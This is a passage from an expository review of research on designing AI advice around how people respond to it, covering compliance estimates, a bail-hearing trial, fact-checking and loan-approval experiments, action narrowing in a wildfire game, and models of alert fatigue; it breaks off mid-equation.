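Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate covers only the decisions that this advice changed. It gives no information about the three quarters of bad cases where the doctor ignored the recommendation. A differently worded recommendation might also change other decisions.

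An algorithm can also choose recommendations as results come in. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) studies how to find the best treatment by choosing which encouragement to give next, when nobody can assign the treatment itself.

### The triage effect and the response effect

McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a recommendation policy into two parts. The *triage effect* is the average payoff if people followed every recommendation and made their usual unaided decisions when they got none. The *response effect* is the difference between this and the actual average payoff.

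For the doctor, recommending treatment in every case has a triage effect of 1. The actual payoff is 2.5, so the response effect is 1.5. Giving no recommendations has a triage effect of 3 and a response effect of 0. The response effect of recommending treatment is positive only because the doctor avoided much of the harm that the advice would otherwise have done, so a positive response effect doesn't mean that the advice helped.

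The response effect also includes changes in cases where the AI says nothing, since people may draw conclusions from its silence.

A designer who knows the outcomes of both actions can calculate the triage effect of any proposed policy from past unaided decisions. To estimate the response effect, the designer has to observe people using the policy or make assumptions about how they would respond.

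### Choosing advice from unaided decisions

A company that has never given advice has no data on compliance. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore look for the recommendation policy with the best worst-case result. They define the *mistake* in a decision as the gain from reversing it, which is negative if the decision was right. Besides monotonicity, they make these assumptions:

- For each kind of case and unaided decision, people comply at least some minimum share of the time, ε.
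- Within each of these groups, compliance is not negatively correlated with mistakes. Roughly, people are no less likely to comply where reversing their decision would help more.
- When people ignore the advice or get none, they do at least as well on average as they did before the software arrived.

The AI then scores each recommendation by multiplying the share of unaided decisions it would reverse by the average gain from reversing them. Making no recommendation scores 0, and the AI picks the option with the highest score.

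For the doctor with private information, "treat" scores 0.4 × (−5) = −2 and "don't treat" scores 0.6 × (−5) = −3, so the AI makes no recommendation. For a doctor who treats a random half of patients, the untreated ones would gain 1 on average from treatment. "Treat" then scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the AI recommends it. If ε is 10%, the recommendation improves the average payoff by at least 0.05.

The resulting policy has the highest triage effect, even though the triage effect assumes perfect compliance. In the worst case the assumptions allow, compliance is unrelated to mistakes, so low compliance shrinks the benefit of good advice but can't make that advice harmful.

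McLaughlin and Spiess also derive a version for decisions that are either right or wrong, where κ measures how selectively people comply. If κ = 3, people are at least three times as likely to comply when their own decision would be wrong as when it would be right. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the AI should recommend the opposite of the unaided decision if at least 1/(1 + κ) of those decisions are wrong. This threshold is 50% for κ = 1 and 25% for κ = 3. The threshold is lower for κ = 3 because, when 25% of decisions are wrong, there are three right decisions for every wrong one, but people are at least three times as likely to reverse a wrong one.

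Researchers can't estimate κ from unaided decisions, but its value affects what the method recommends. When McLaughlin and Spiess applied the method to unaided decisions from their hiring experiment, the recommendations changed several times as κ rose. They acknowledge that they couldn't have told from those data alone which version would work best.

The threshold is also too cautious when κ is smaller than ε. Suppose 80% of rejected applicants are good, ε is 0.5 and κ is 0.1. Recommending that managers hire them would correct at least 40 mistakes per 100 applicants and create at most 20. But the formula sets a threshold of 91%, so the AI makes no recommendation. The proof that this policy is optimal lets the worst-case compliance rate rise to ε/κ, which here is an impossible 500%.

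A more serious limitation is that the designer has to know which unaided decisions were mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess knew this because they invented the applicants, but a real company rarely finds out how good the people it rejected would have been.

### Comparing outcomes by the advice given

The designer can assign recommendation policies to cases at random and compare the average outcomes, without knowing which decisions were mistakes. This is an *intent-to-treat* comparison, because it groups cases by the policy they were assigned and not by what people did. In the doctor's case, the average payoff is 2.5 with advice to treat and 3 without advice, so giving no advice is better. The designer can conclude this without knowing how often the doctor follows advice, what the doctor knew or what would have happened to any patient under the other decision.

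Comparing whole policies in this way allows people to respond to the same recommendation differently under different policies, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess's method of combining the best recommendations from several policies requires their responses to stay the same.

An intent-to-treat comparison doesn't show why a recommendation had the effect it did. If the average outcome didn't change, everyone may have ignored the recommendation, or it may have done as much harm as good. These two cases call for different improvements. The comparison also can't be used to predict how an untested recommendation would do.

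### A trial of advice to judges

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring system, the Public Safety Assessment, recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a random selection of cases, but the researchers had it for every case. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% where the judge had, so nearly all the agreement would have occurred anyway.

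The compliance formula gives a rough estimate of how often the advice changed the judge's decision. Where the system recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail 14.9% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 11.4% after seeing it. Compliance was therefore about 23% among cases where the judge would otherwise have imposed cash bail. Where the system recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation reduced the share of signature bonds from 56.7% to 48.4%, so compliance was about 15%. The standard errors are about 11 and 6 percentage points, and both compliance estimates assume monotonicity.

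It is harder to tell whether these changes were improvements. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have committed a crime after release on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues partly solve it by relying on random assignment, which makes the two groups alike apart from chance.

Suppose each group has 100 people, and the same number in each would behave well if released on a signature bond. In the group without advice, 60 people get a signature bond and behave well. In the group with advice, only 55 do. The other 5 must have received cash bail, so the advice led to 5 more unnecessary bail decisions. The total number of such decisions is unknown. It could have risen from 5 to 10, or from 20 to 25.

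By this method, the recommendations had no significant effect on the judge's error rate. The calculation relies on the exclusion restriction and on the assumption that advice in one case didn't influence the judge's decisions in others. The researchers analysed only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible.

The trial never let the system decide alone, so its error rate could only be estimated within a range. The range was still informative because in most disagreements the system recommended cash bail but the judge granted a signature bond, so the outcome was known. The system alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. It was especially likely to recommend cash bail for people who would have behaved well.

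### The person's intention as data

The AI can't observe a person's private information, but what the person intends to do may reveal some of it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2020), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, study an AI that learns the person's intended action before choosing its own. When the doctor who can tell the cases apart intends to treat, the AI can infer that the case is a good one. If the AI acts on that inference, the average payoff is 3, compared with 1 under the automation benchmark.

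Even a bad decision-maker can be informative. Suppose another doctor treats all the bad cases and none of the good ones, earning −2 on average. An AI that knows this can do the opposite of what the doctor intends and also earn 3.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that giving an AI the person's intended decision never lowers the best achievable reward, but adds nothing if that decision depends only on information the AI already has. They illustrate the benefit with a simulated physician who decides at each visit whether to give a drug. The physician knows the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth. The AI receives only the corticosteroid level, although it has an exact model of the simulation. On its own, the AI did no better than choosing at random, and the physician did worse than random. An AI that also received the physician's intended decision did better than either.

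To plan over several visits, the AI can treat the intended action as part of the state and solve an ordinary Markov decision process. This works if the hidden factors at each visit affect only that visit's decision, its reward, and the patient's next state. A real patient's wealth would carry over from one visit to the next, so the physician's earlier intentions might contain further information.

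The AI can learn the effect of each action by asking what the person intends to do and then choosing an action at random. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call this counterfactual randomisation. But *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical, and proposes learning from records of compliance instead. Suppose rich patients always take a treatment, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. Anyone who takes it without a prescription must be rich, so the records can reveal a patient's wealth, which the AI couldn't observe directly.

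Knowing the doctor's intention helps less when the AI can only advise. If the doctor who gets everything backwards accepts a quarter of recommendations to do the opposite, the average payoff rises from −2 to −0.75, compared with 3 if the doctor accepted them all. Doctors who realise how the AI uses their answers may also stop answering honestly.

### Are responses harder to identify than the environment?

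McLaughlin and Sinchaisri write that human behaviour is "what requires careful identification", while the environment is often known from past data or expertise. Their method assumes the designer knows the environment dynamics. This is reasonable for the charging game, because the researchers wrote its rules, but it doesn't show that the dynamics are easier to learn than human behaviour.

The best argument for their view comes from the records that companies usually have. Zhou (2023) points out in *Mind the Gap* that algorithms tend to give the same advice in every case of the same kind, while people's actions still vary. When the repair app recommends method a, 70% of technicians use it and the rest use b, for an average payoff of 8.2. If the app has always recommended a, the records show the payoffs of both methods (10 and 4) but not what technicians would do without the advice, so the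 only uncertainty is about their response. If the advice never discouraged anyone from using a, anywhere from 0% to 70% of technicians would use a without it, and their average payoff would be between 4 and 8.2.

Measurements of how people respond to recommendations also tend to be less transferable than measurements of how well the recommended actions work. If a repair method works equally well for every technician, a company can measure its benefit once and use the result for years. But compliance may vary between technicians and may change whenever the company changes its recommendation policy.

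Zhou assumes that people don't use private information about the outcomes when they make decisions. If technicians choose option a mainly for jobs where it works well, the recorded average of 10 is too high for the other jobs. Zhou also assumes that people's responses to each recommendation stay the same, and so considers the method best suited to small changes to an existing policy.

When people act on private information, the effects of their actions can be harder to identify than their response to advice. A designer can randomise advice but usually not decisions. In the doctor's case, a large enough trial of random advice would measure the 25% compliance rate exactly. It would also show that treatment gains 5 in the 60% of cases that the doctor treats anyway, and loses 5 in the 10% that the doctor treats only when advised to. But the doctor never treats the remaining 30%, so the trial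 can't measure the effect of treatment there. If the designer knows only that this effect is between −5 and 5, the average effect across all patients could be anywhere from 1 to 4, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, note that past data can't show the reward of an action that nobody takes in a given kind of case. They suggest that experts who always make the same choice may do so because they know it is right. That would be true of the doctor who can tell the cases apart, but it is an additional assumption that the data don't establish.

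What a designer can identify therefore depends on the type of data:

| Data | Responses to advice | Effects of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided decisions and their outcomes | Baseline policy only | Actions people actually take, if they have no private information |
| Records from one fixed recommendation policy | Only the advice that each kind of case received | Actions people actually take, if they have no private information |
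| Randomised advice | Each policy tested | With private information, an average for the decisions that the advice changed |
| Stated intentions, then randomised advice | Each policy tested, for each intended action | The same average, for each intended action |
| Randomised actions, as in a drug trial | None | Average effect of each action tested |

The entries for private information also assume exclusion and monotonicity.

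Engineers can sometimes measure a system's dynamics, such as how a machine wears, without involving the people who will use the advice. In those cases, people's responses to the advice are usually harder to estimate than the dynamics. In hiring or bail decisions, the effects of actions can be at least as hard to identify as the responses, because decision-makers often have information the software lacks and nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision.

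## Experiments that designed AI advice around the human response

Few designers have enough data to estimate how people would respond to every possible recommendation policy. Researchers have tried approaches that need less data, using a guess about when people follow advice, a single measured curve, or one adjustable setting. They tested these approaches in experiments where people hired fictional job applicants, checked facts, or fought simulated wildfires.

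### Advice for the cases where people are unsure

McLaughlin and Spiess invented 25 job applicants and asked people online to hire only the good ones. Whether an applicant was good depended on the role they had applied for and on their personality type, a letter from A to E. Participants saw the role, and the software saw the type. Each type had five applicants:

| Type | Engineering (2) | Sales (2) | Communications (1) |
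|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad |
| B and C | Good | Good | Bad |
| D | Good | Good | Good |
| E | Good | Bad | Good |

Someone who knew only the role could get 76% of decisions right by hiring everyone in Engineering and Sales. Software given only the type could also get 76% right by rejecting everyone of type A and hiring everyone else.

Participants could look at a chart of this information at any time, and those with advice also saw which types the software recommended. They received $2.04 for about 12 minutes' work, plus $2 if one randomly chosen decision was right, but they never learned which decisions were right. Of the 1,675 people who started, about 35% failed a comprehension test. The remaining 1,083 made 25 decisions each. About 120 of these people had no advice, and the rest were split among four recommendation rules, with about 240 people per rule.

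Each rule would be best for people who behave in a particular way. People might follow every recommendation, or they might follow recommendations except on Engineering applicants, whom they know to be good. When the software says nothing, they might decide at random, or they might use the role sensibly. Combining these possibilities gives the four rules:

| Rule | Don't hire | Hire | No recommendation | Presumed compliance | Presumed decisions without a recommendation |
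|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | A | B, C, D, E | None | Always | Random |
| Complementary | A, E | B, C, D | None | Except on Engineering | Random |
| Triage | A | D, E | B, C | Always | Sensible |
| Complementary Triage | A, E | D | B, C | Except on Engineering | Sensible |

The Predictive rule, which is the automation benchmark, recommends hiring type E because three of those five applicants are good. But two of the three good applicants are engineers, whom participants would hire anyway. Two of the remaining three applicants are bad, so the Complementary rule recommends rejecting type E. Someone who always followed the Complementary rule would get only 72% right, less than with the Predictive rule, so it is better advice only if people overrule it on engineers.

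For types B and C, a sensible person can make the right decision from the role alone, so the two Triage rules give no recommendation.

The next table compares the results with the accuracy each rule would achieve if people behaved exactly as presumed:

| Rule | Correct if people behave as presumed | Correct in the experiment | Went against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 69.5% | – |
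| Predictive | 76% | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Triage | 84% | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary Triage | 96% | 80.1% | 28.2% |
| Complementary | 88% | 81.6% | 25.6% |

People advised by the most accurate predictor did only as well as the software alone. They overrode a fifth of its recommendations, so their good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. People advised by each of the other three rules did significantly better than both unaided people and the software alone. The difference between the Complementary and Complementary Triage rules could be due to chance.

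The Complementary rule worked because people usually overruled it on engineers. The assumption that people would decide sensibly was less accurate. Unaided participants seemed to hire each type of applicant about as often as applicants of that type were good, so they hired about 60% of Sales applicants instead of all of them. Hiring this way would give an accuracy of 71%, close to the 69.5% observed. It also explains why the Complementary Triage rule, the best of the four for a perfectly rational person, fell so far short of 96%. That rule left people to decide on types B and C alone, and unaided participants got only about three quarters of those right.

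Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 answered at least one question about their rule incorrectly. This group did as well as the other participants with the Predictive rule, but did no better with the other three rules than with that one. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that people need to understand a rule to benefit from advice of this kind. Carelessness might also explain the difference, since people who misread the rule may also have paid less attention to the applicants.

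The approach requires a good guess about where people are confident. In this experiment, the researchers knew that participants would recognise good engineers because they had told participants this. They also knew how role, type and quality were related, which a real company might not know.

### One curve in place of a full model

Researchers can also measure one feature of people's behaviour and calculate the best policy from it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) does this for people who decide whether statements are true. An AI gives each statement a probability x of being true. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements with x = 0.7 are true. V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x.

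The central assumption is that V doesn't depend on the disclosure policy, the rule for what the AI tells people. Under this assumption, people should be equally accurate whether the AI says "70%" about a statement it has assessed at 70% or about every statement in a group, half of which it has assessed at 50% and half at 90%. The wording of the message shouldn't matter either.

This is less restrictive than assuming a fixed response to each recommendation. In the earlier hiring example, "hire" meant a 90% chance of a good applicant under rule A and 54% under rule B. V can be the same under both rules, because it describes the response to each probability, not to the word "hire". The assumption also allows people to misjudge probabilities, or to check less carefully when the AI is confident, as long as their behaviour depends only on x.

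The assumption fails when a person has exactly the same information as the AI. If the AI gives a statement a 50% chance of being true because it has no information about it, the person has none either and is right half the time. If the 50% is an average over statements that the AI can correctly classify as true or false, the person can classify them too and is always right.

To find the best policy, the designer first measures V by showing people exact probabilities, and counts how often the AI gives each one. The AI alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". The best available accuracy at x is therefore

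W(x) = max{ V(x), x, 1 − x }

The designer automates a case when x or 1 − x is the largest of the three, and otherwise gives it to a person.

The AI can also pool cases by giving only their average probability. The full problem is to choose the pooling that maximizes the average of W. If V is convex (curves upwards like a U), pooling can't help. In the experiment, for example, V was about 0.73 at x = 0.24 and 0.79 at x = 0.81. With equal numbers of both kinds of statement, people would get 76% right if they saw the exact figures and about 63% right if they saw only the average, 52.5%.

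Pooling can help if V has a different shape. For instance, if people stopped checking whenever the AI seemed confident, hiding some of that confidence might make them more accurate.

### Five predictions and a second experiment

Agarwal and colleagues used statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of which were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and would have got 73.3% right by itself. In stage 1 (July 2024), 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's estimate and a link to a Google search, and learned the right answer after each judgement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving accurate probability estimates improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

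Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the AI, but each did better on different statements. At x = 0.5, where the AI could only guess, participants got 62% right. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI. V was approximately convex, so the best policy was to automate the statements on which the AI was confident and show people the exact probability for the rest.

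The researchers used V to predict the accuracy of this policy and four others, then tested all five in September 2024. Each of the 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, show only the average probability for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
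| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points. The 73.5% is the stage 1 result, since the policy was the same. The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points, so people still helped. But when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

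The errors for the two automated policies are small partly because the AI decides more than half of the statements under them, and the researchers calculated its accuracy on those statements in advance. Any error in predicting what people do on the rest therefore shrinks by more than half in the total.

The individual stoplight messages are a harder test of V. It predicted that people would be 73% accurate when shown "24%" and 79% accurate when shown "81%", and they were 73% and 78% accurate. A designer who assumed that the messages would not change people's accuracy would have predicted 61% and 74%, which is how accurate people were on the same statements without the AI's probabilities.

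### Where the assumption failed

People who couldn't see the AI's probabilities did 1.6 points better than V predicted. A likely reason is that the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. Even when participants couldn't see the AI's probability, their accuracy varied with it in a way that the assumption rules out for rational people whose knowledge is independent of the AI's.

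The 1.6-point miss matters for a question a designer might ask first, whether showing the probabilities is worthwhile at all. Agarwal and colleagues predicted a gain of 6.2 points, and the actual gain was 3.5. The rest of that error arose because people who saw exact probabilities did 1.2 points worse than in stage 1. The policy hadn't changed, so this doesn't count against the assumption, but it shows that V can differ between two similar groups of participants.

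The differences between the stage 1 predictions and the results are jointly significant (p = 0.01). When Agarwal and colleagues re-estimated V from stage 2 data, the differences were no longer significant (p = 0.17), although the prediction for people without the probabilities was still too low. They argue that the best policy would probably be the same under a weaker assumption that lets accuracy depend on the whole range of cases behind a message, not just the average.

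### Less effort and too much confidence

Seeing the AI's probabilities made people work less. The average time per statement fell from 48 to 45 seconds, and the share of statements for which they used outside sources fell from 69% to 63%. The reduction was largest when the AI was confident. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort hardly affected the quality of people's own information, except on statements the AI rated as probably false. Automation saved far more work, with the best policy taking an average of 20 seconds of human time per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

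Participants may have responded too little to the AI because they distrusted it or because they were overconfident in their own information. To separate these explanations, the researchers estimated how participants combined their own information with the AI's probability, and compared this with Bayes' rule. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting the neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. This analysis requires stronger assumptions than the predictions do. For example, it assumes that everyone combines the two sources in the same way.

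### Allowing for changes in belief

An appendix shows why it matters that people know which cases they are getting. It considers an AI that can automatically approve statements it thinks are true but can't reject any. The best such policy approves every statement to which the AI assigns a probability of being true above 58%, and leaves the rest to people without showing them the probabilities.

If people judged these statements as they did in the full mixture, they would get 61.2% right. V predicts 65.3%, because people would know that the AI had removed most of the true statements and would be more suspicious of the rest. Nobody tested this policy, so the 4-point difference is between two predictions.

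The same appendix considers exaggeration, which Garcia and colleagues inferred from hotel price recommendations. Since people respond too little to the AI, a designer might have it show "100%" whenever its actual probability is at least 75%, and "0%" whenever it is at most 32%. If people took these figures at face value, the designer could expect 74.7% accuracy without automating anything. Once people learned what the figures really meant, the exaggeration would only hide information, and accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for honest probabilities.

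### The same people with a better AI

The August 2026 version of the paper also replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that gets 86.4% of statements right with web access. Agarwal and colleagues combined the newer model's probabilities with the V from stage 1, without recruiting new participants. The best policy now gives people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5%, and improves on full automation by 0.4 points, down from 2.3. If people had to make every decision after seeing the newer model's probabilities, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than if the AI decided alone.

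These estimates assume that V stays the same when either the disclosure policy or the AI changes. It is doubtful that V stays the same when the AI changes, because GPT-4o had no internet access and people could look up facts that it couldn't. If the newer model searches the web and still gives a probability of 50%, a person who runs the same search may not find the answer either. V(0.5) could then be below the 62% measured in stage 1, and people would add even less. Errors in the data also obscure the comparison. When the researchers checked 20 statements that the newer model had apparently got wrong, 12 had an incorrect or ambiguous official answer.

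### When a yes-or-no signal works better

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, by contrast, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found that people can make more accurate decisions when they don't see the AI's exact probability estimate. They asked 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's exact estimate, and others saw only whether the estimate was above 30%, 50% or 70%. The 50% threshold worked best. Specialists who saw whether the estimate was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact estimate and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact estimate.

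A less informative signal can help people who misuse the full information. Suppose half the applicants have a 55% chance of repaying and half have a 95% chance. A specialist has unfounded doubts about all of them and approves only if the AI shows at least a 60% chance. With exact figures, the specialist rejects the first group, which is right 45% of the time, and approves the second, which is right 95% of the time, for an average of 70%. If the AI shows only "above 50%" for every applicant, their average chance of repaying is 75%, so the specialist approves everyone and is right 75% of the time.

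In this example, V is 0.45 at x = 0.55, 0.75 at x = 0.75 and 0.95 at x = 0.95. V at x = 0.75 is higher than the average of V at the other two points, so V isn't convex and pooling helps.

The two experiments differ in what people knew. The fact-checkers could look things up, and were most useful when the AI was unsure. In the loan experiment, the specialists' own judgement added no useful information to the AI's estimate, so departing from the AI's implied recommendation was, on average, a mistake. A yes-or-no signal reduced those departures. Agarwal and colleagues similarly find in their own data that a binary signal, with a threshold of about 52%, would be best if the aim were to make fact-checkers agree with the AI as often as possible.

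The specialists knew nothing that the AI didn't, so the AI alone would have done even better. The binary signal closed 40% of the gap between specialists with the exact estimate and a perfectly rational decision-maker. The lender could gain the remaining 6 points or so by automating the decision. The signal is therefore most useful where a person has to decide but knows no more than the AI. An underwriter who had interviewed the applicant might know more, and might then need the exact estimate to weigh against the interview.

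### Removing options instead of recommending one

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the AI scores every possible action, and the person has to choose from those with the highest scores. This avoids the problem of compliance because people can't ignore the AI completely.

The system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then keeps every action whose score is within ε of the best. If four actions score 1, 0.93, 0.7 and 0, ε = 0.1 keeps the first two. At ε = 1 the person can choose any action, and at ε = 0 the AI in effect decides alone. The best setting is therefore at least as good on average as either the person or the AI alone, provided the designer can find it.

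To make it easier to find, the system adds a small amount of random noise to every score except the highest. Without this noise, the action scoring 0.93 would suddenly enter the set when ε reached 0.07. With the noise, its chance of being included rises gradually, so similar values of ε give similar average results, and testing one value also provides evidence about nearby ones.

The designer can then search for the best ε with a bandit algorithm, which tries options with unknown payoffs and concentrates on the promising ones:

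1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals.
2. Have people complete a batch of tasks with ε at the midpoint of each interval, and average the results.
3. Discard intervals whose average is too far below the best.
4. Halve the intervals that remain and repeat with larger batches until the budget runs out.

The method doesn't require a model of how people choose from a set, but it assumes that they respond to a given set in the same way whatever the value of ε. If people who usually saw two options became less careful than people who usually saw ten, the mathematical guarantee of smooth results would no longer hold.

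The experiment used a game in which a wildfire spreads across a 10 × 10 map. At each step the player chooses one burning square to extinguish, aiming to save as much forest as possible. A neural network trained on the game scored the burning squares, and the system faded out those the player couldn't choose. The 1,600 participants played 10 games each, at various values of ε.

With ε at about 0.1, players with the narrowed choice did 29.65% better than players who could choose any burning square, and 2.31% better than the AI alone. Most of the improvement came from the AI. If unaided players lost 100 squares, the AI alone would lose about 72, and players with the narrowed choice would lose about 70.

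The 2.31% may be slightly too high. Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of settings and reported the best one from the same data, without testing it on a new group, so the result probably includes some luck. The players also had no information that the AI lacked, because it had access to the whole map. They could improve on the AI only because it was imperfect, so they might add nothing to a better-trained one.

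The researchers ran the bandit algorithm only after the experiment, on simulated trials drawn from the recorded games. It found better settings than spreading the same number of trials evenly across the whole range. The algorithm requires a limit on how steeply results can change with ε. The limit they prove for this game is over 1.5 million, which is far too loose to rule out any settings, so they used 150 instead. The search worked with that value, but the proof doesn't show that 150 is a valid limit.

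### What each approach can predict about an untried policy

All three approaches assume that something stays the same when the policy changes, and this determines how far their predictions extend:

| Approach | What has to stay the same | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Guess when people comply | Whether people follow advice in each kind of case | Which rule would be best if the guess is right |
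| Measure V(x) | Accuracy at each disclosed probability | The accuracy of any mix of disclosure and automation |
| Tune the set of actions | How people choose from a given set | Results at settings close to those already tested |

The hiring experiment shows how much a prediction can depend on the guess about how people will respond. If people had behaved as each rule presumed, the Complementary Triage rule would have come first by 8 points. Instead it came second to the Complementary rule, which scored 6 points fewer than presumed. Predicting results this way is still useful for choosing which few of the 243 possible rules to test.

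V gives the most detailed predictions, but only for one kind of change. It can't predict whether an explanation or different wording would help, because of the assumption that messages with the same probability have the same effect. In its present form, it also applies only to separate decisions with a known set of answers. In the wildfire game, each choice changes the next situation, so a single accuracy curve wouldn't be enough.

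The action-set approach can handle sequences of decisions, but it doesn't predict how a policy outside its one range of settings would perform. For example, Straitouri and colleagues use the same ε throughout the game, so their data don't show what would happen if players had more freedom when few squares were burning.

### Do the results carry over to professionals?

Three of these four experiments used online participants doing unfamiliar tasks, so their mistakes may not be the ones professionals make. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers gave too much weight to their own information and almost the right weight to the AI's. In an earlier study by the same research group, professional radiologists weighed their own information about right but gave the AI's far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.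 Two studies of different tasks can't establish this, but they are enough to show that a hospital shouldn't use a V measured on amateur fact-checkers.

Professionals may also adjust their effort more. In Dell'Acqua's field experiment, a more precise AI reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and recruiters made more accurate decisions with a less precise one. If V could describe those recruiters, it wouldn't be convex, and showing them exact probabilities wouldn't be the best policy.

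The loan experiment used professionals, but they reviewed simplified applications, earned 10 cents for each correct decision, and could not lose their jobs over a bad loan. If people fear blame for overruling a recommendation, as some judges seem to, they could decide differently when told "the AI recommends detention" than when told "the AI estimates a 60% risk", even if both messages imply the same risk. That would violate the assumption behind V.

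Differences between individuals may also matter more in the workplace. In the loan experiment, men gained almost four times as much from AI help as women, and less experienced people gained more than experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points. Agarwal and colleagues did a similar calculation for the fact-checkers and found almost no benefit from tailoring the policy to different groups.

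The methods may transfer to other settings better than the numerical results. A company can estimate V for its own staff, and might not need an experiment if it already shows them the AI's probabilities and later learns the right answers. For many medical images, a later test confirms the diagnosis, but the right answers are much harder to get in hiring or bail because of the selective labels problem. Narrowing people's options needs no model of the person, but it does need many trials at different settings, which are practical in a game but not in a fire service.

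The hiring game may be the least realistic of the experiments, because participants had a complete chart of which applicants were good. Yet even after reading an explanation, about 39% of participants who received advice misunderstood something about how the software worked. Managers would have more time to learn a rule, but it would be based on far more than five letters.

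## How responses change with experience

The repair app's records might show that technicians used method a 70% of the time last year and 90% this year, on the same advice. Last year, 40% would have chosen method a without the app, and half of the other 60% switched to it when the app recommended it. Perhaps technicians now trust the app more, so five in six of that 60% switch. Or perhaps they have learned that method a works better, so 80% would choose it without the app and half of the other 20% switch. Both explanations give 90%, but if the company turns the app off, use of method a falls to 40% under the first and 80% under the second.

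In the first story the person's compliance has changed, and in the second their baseline policy has. The advice may have caused either change, so an AI's recommendation today can also affect how the person responds tomorrow. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri allow both compliance and the baseline policy to depend on the past, but they treat the compliance function as fixed and leave its evolution to later work.

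Trust, attention and skill don't appear in the records, so an AI that plans for them has to treat them as a hidden part of the state and infer them from what people do. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the AI plans with a probability distribution over the hidden part, as in Dave and colleagues' model.

### Advice that people stop listening to

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model "alert fatigue", in which people who get too many needless messages start to ignore the important ones. The hidden state is a single number between 0 and 1, the person's engagement θ. Each step runs as follows:

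1. The situation is either familiar or unfamiliar, and the AI can see which. It switches with probability 0.1 per step.
2. The AI gives advice, which is always right, or stays silent.
3. If there is advice, the person follows it with probability θ. Otherwise they decide alone and are right with probability α, which is 1 in familiar situations and 0.3 in unfamiliar ones.
4. Engagement changes. Advice that the person didn't need lowers it to (1 − η)θ. If they needed the advice, engagement rises to θ + η(1 − θ), whether they followed it or ignored it and made a mistake. A mistake made without advice raises it in the same way, and a right decision without advice leaves it alone.
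5. The AI earns 1 if the decision was right. It sees the result, but not θ or whether the person was listening.

With η = 0.3, five needless messages in a row reduce engagement from 1 to 0.17. If the AI then gives advice in an unfamiliar situation, the person has a 42% chance of deciding correctly (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3). The chance would have been 100% if the AI had stayed silent until then.

The AI learns about a person's engagement, θ, from whether their decisions are right. Suppose it assigns equal probability to θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, and gives advice in an unfamiliar situation. The person would decide correctly 93% of the time if θ is 0.9 and 37% of the time if it is 0.1, so a right decision raises the probability that θ is 0.9 to 0.93/(0.93 + 0.37), or about 72%. The AI then applies step 4 to both values.

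In a simulation of 100 decisions, where the situation changed every 20 steps, 91% of decisions were correct with timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. These figures overstate how well all three policies perform. Without advice, people should be right 65% of the time if the two situations are equally common. Steyvers and Mayer's wider set of simulations came close to this, with 65.1% for no advice, 83.6% for constant advice and 86.6% for timed advice under the same settings. Timed advice was therefore about 3 percentage points better than constant advice. This advantage ranged from zero, when people often needed help even in familiar situations, to 6 points, when engagement was slow to recover.

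Working through the equations also shows that the AI doesn't need to know θ at all. Compared with silence, advice raises the chance of a right decision now by (1 − α)θ and lowers expected engagement at the next step by ηαθ. Let B be the discounted value of an extra unit of engagement from the next step onwards. The AI should then advise when

(1 − α)θ > ηαθB,

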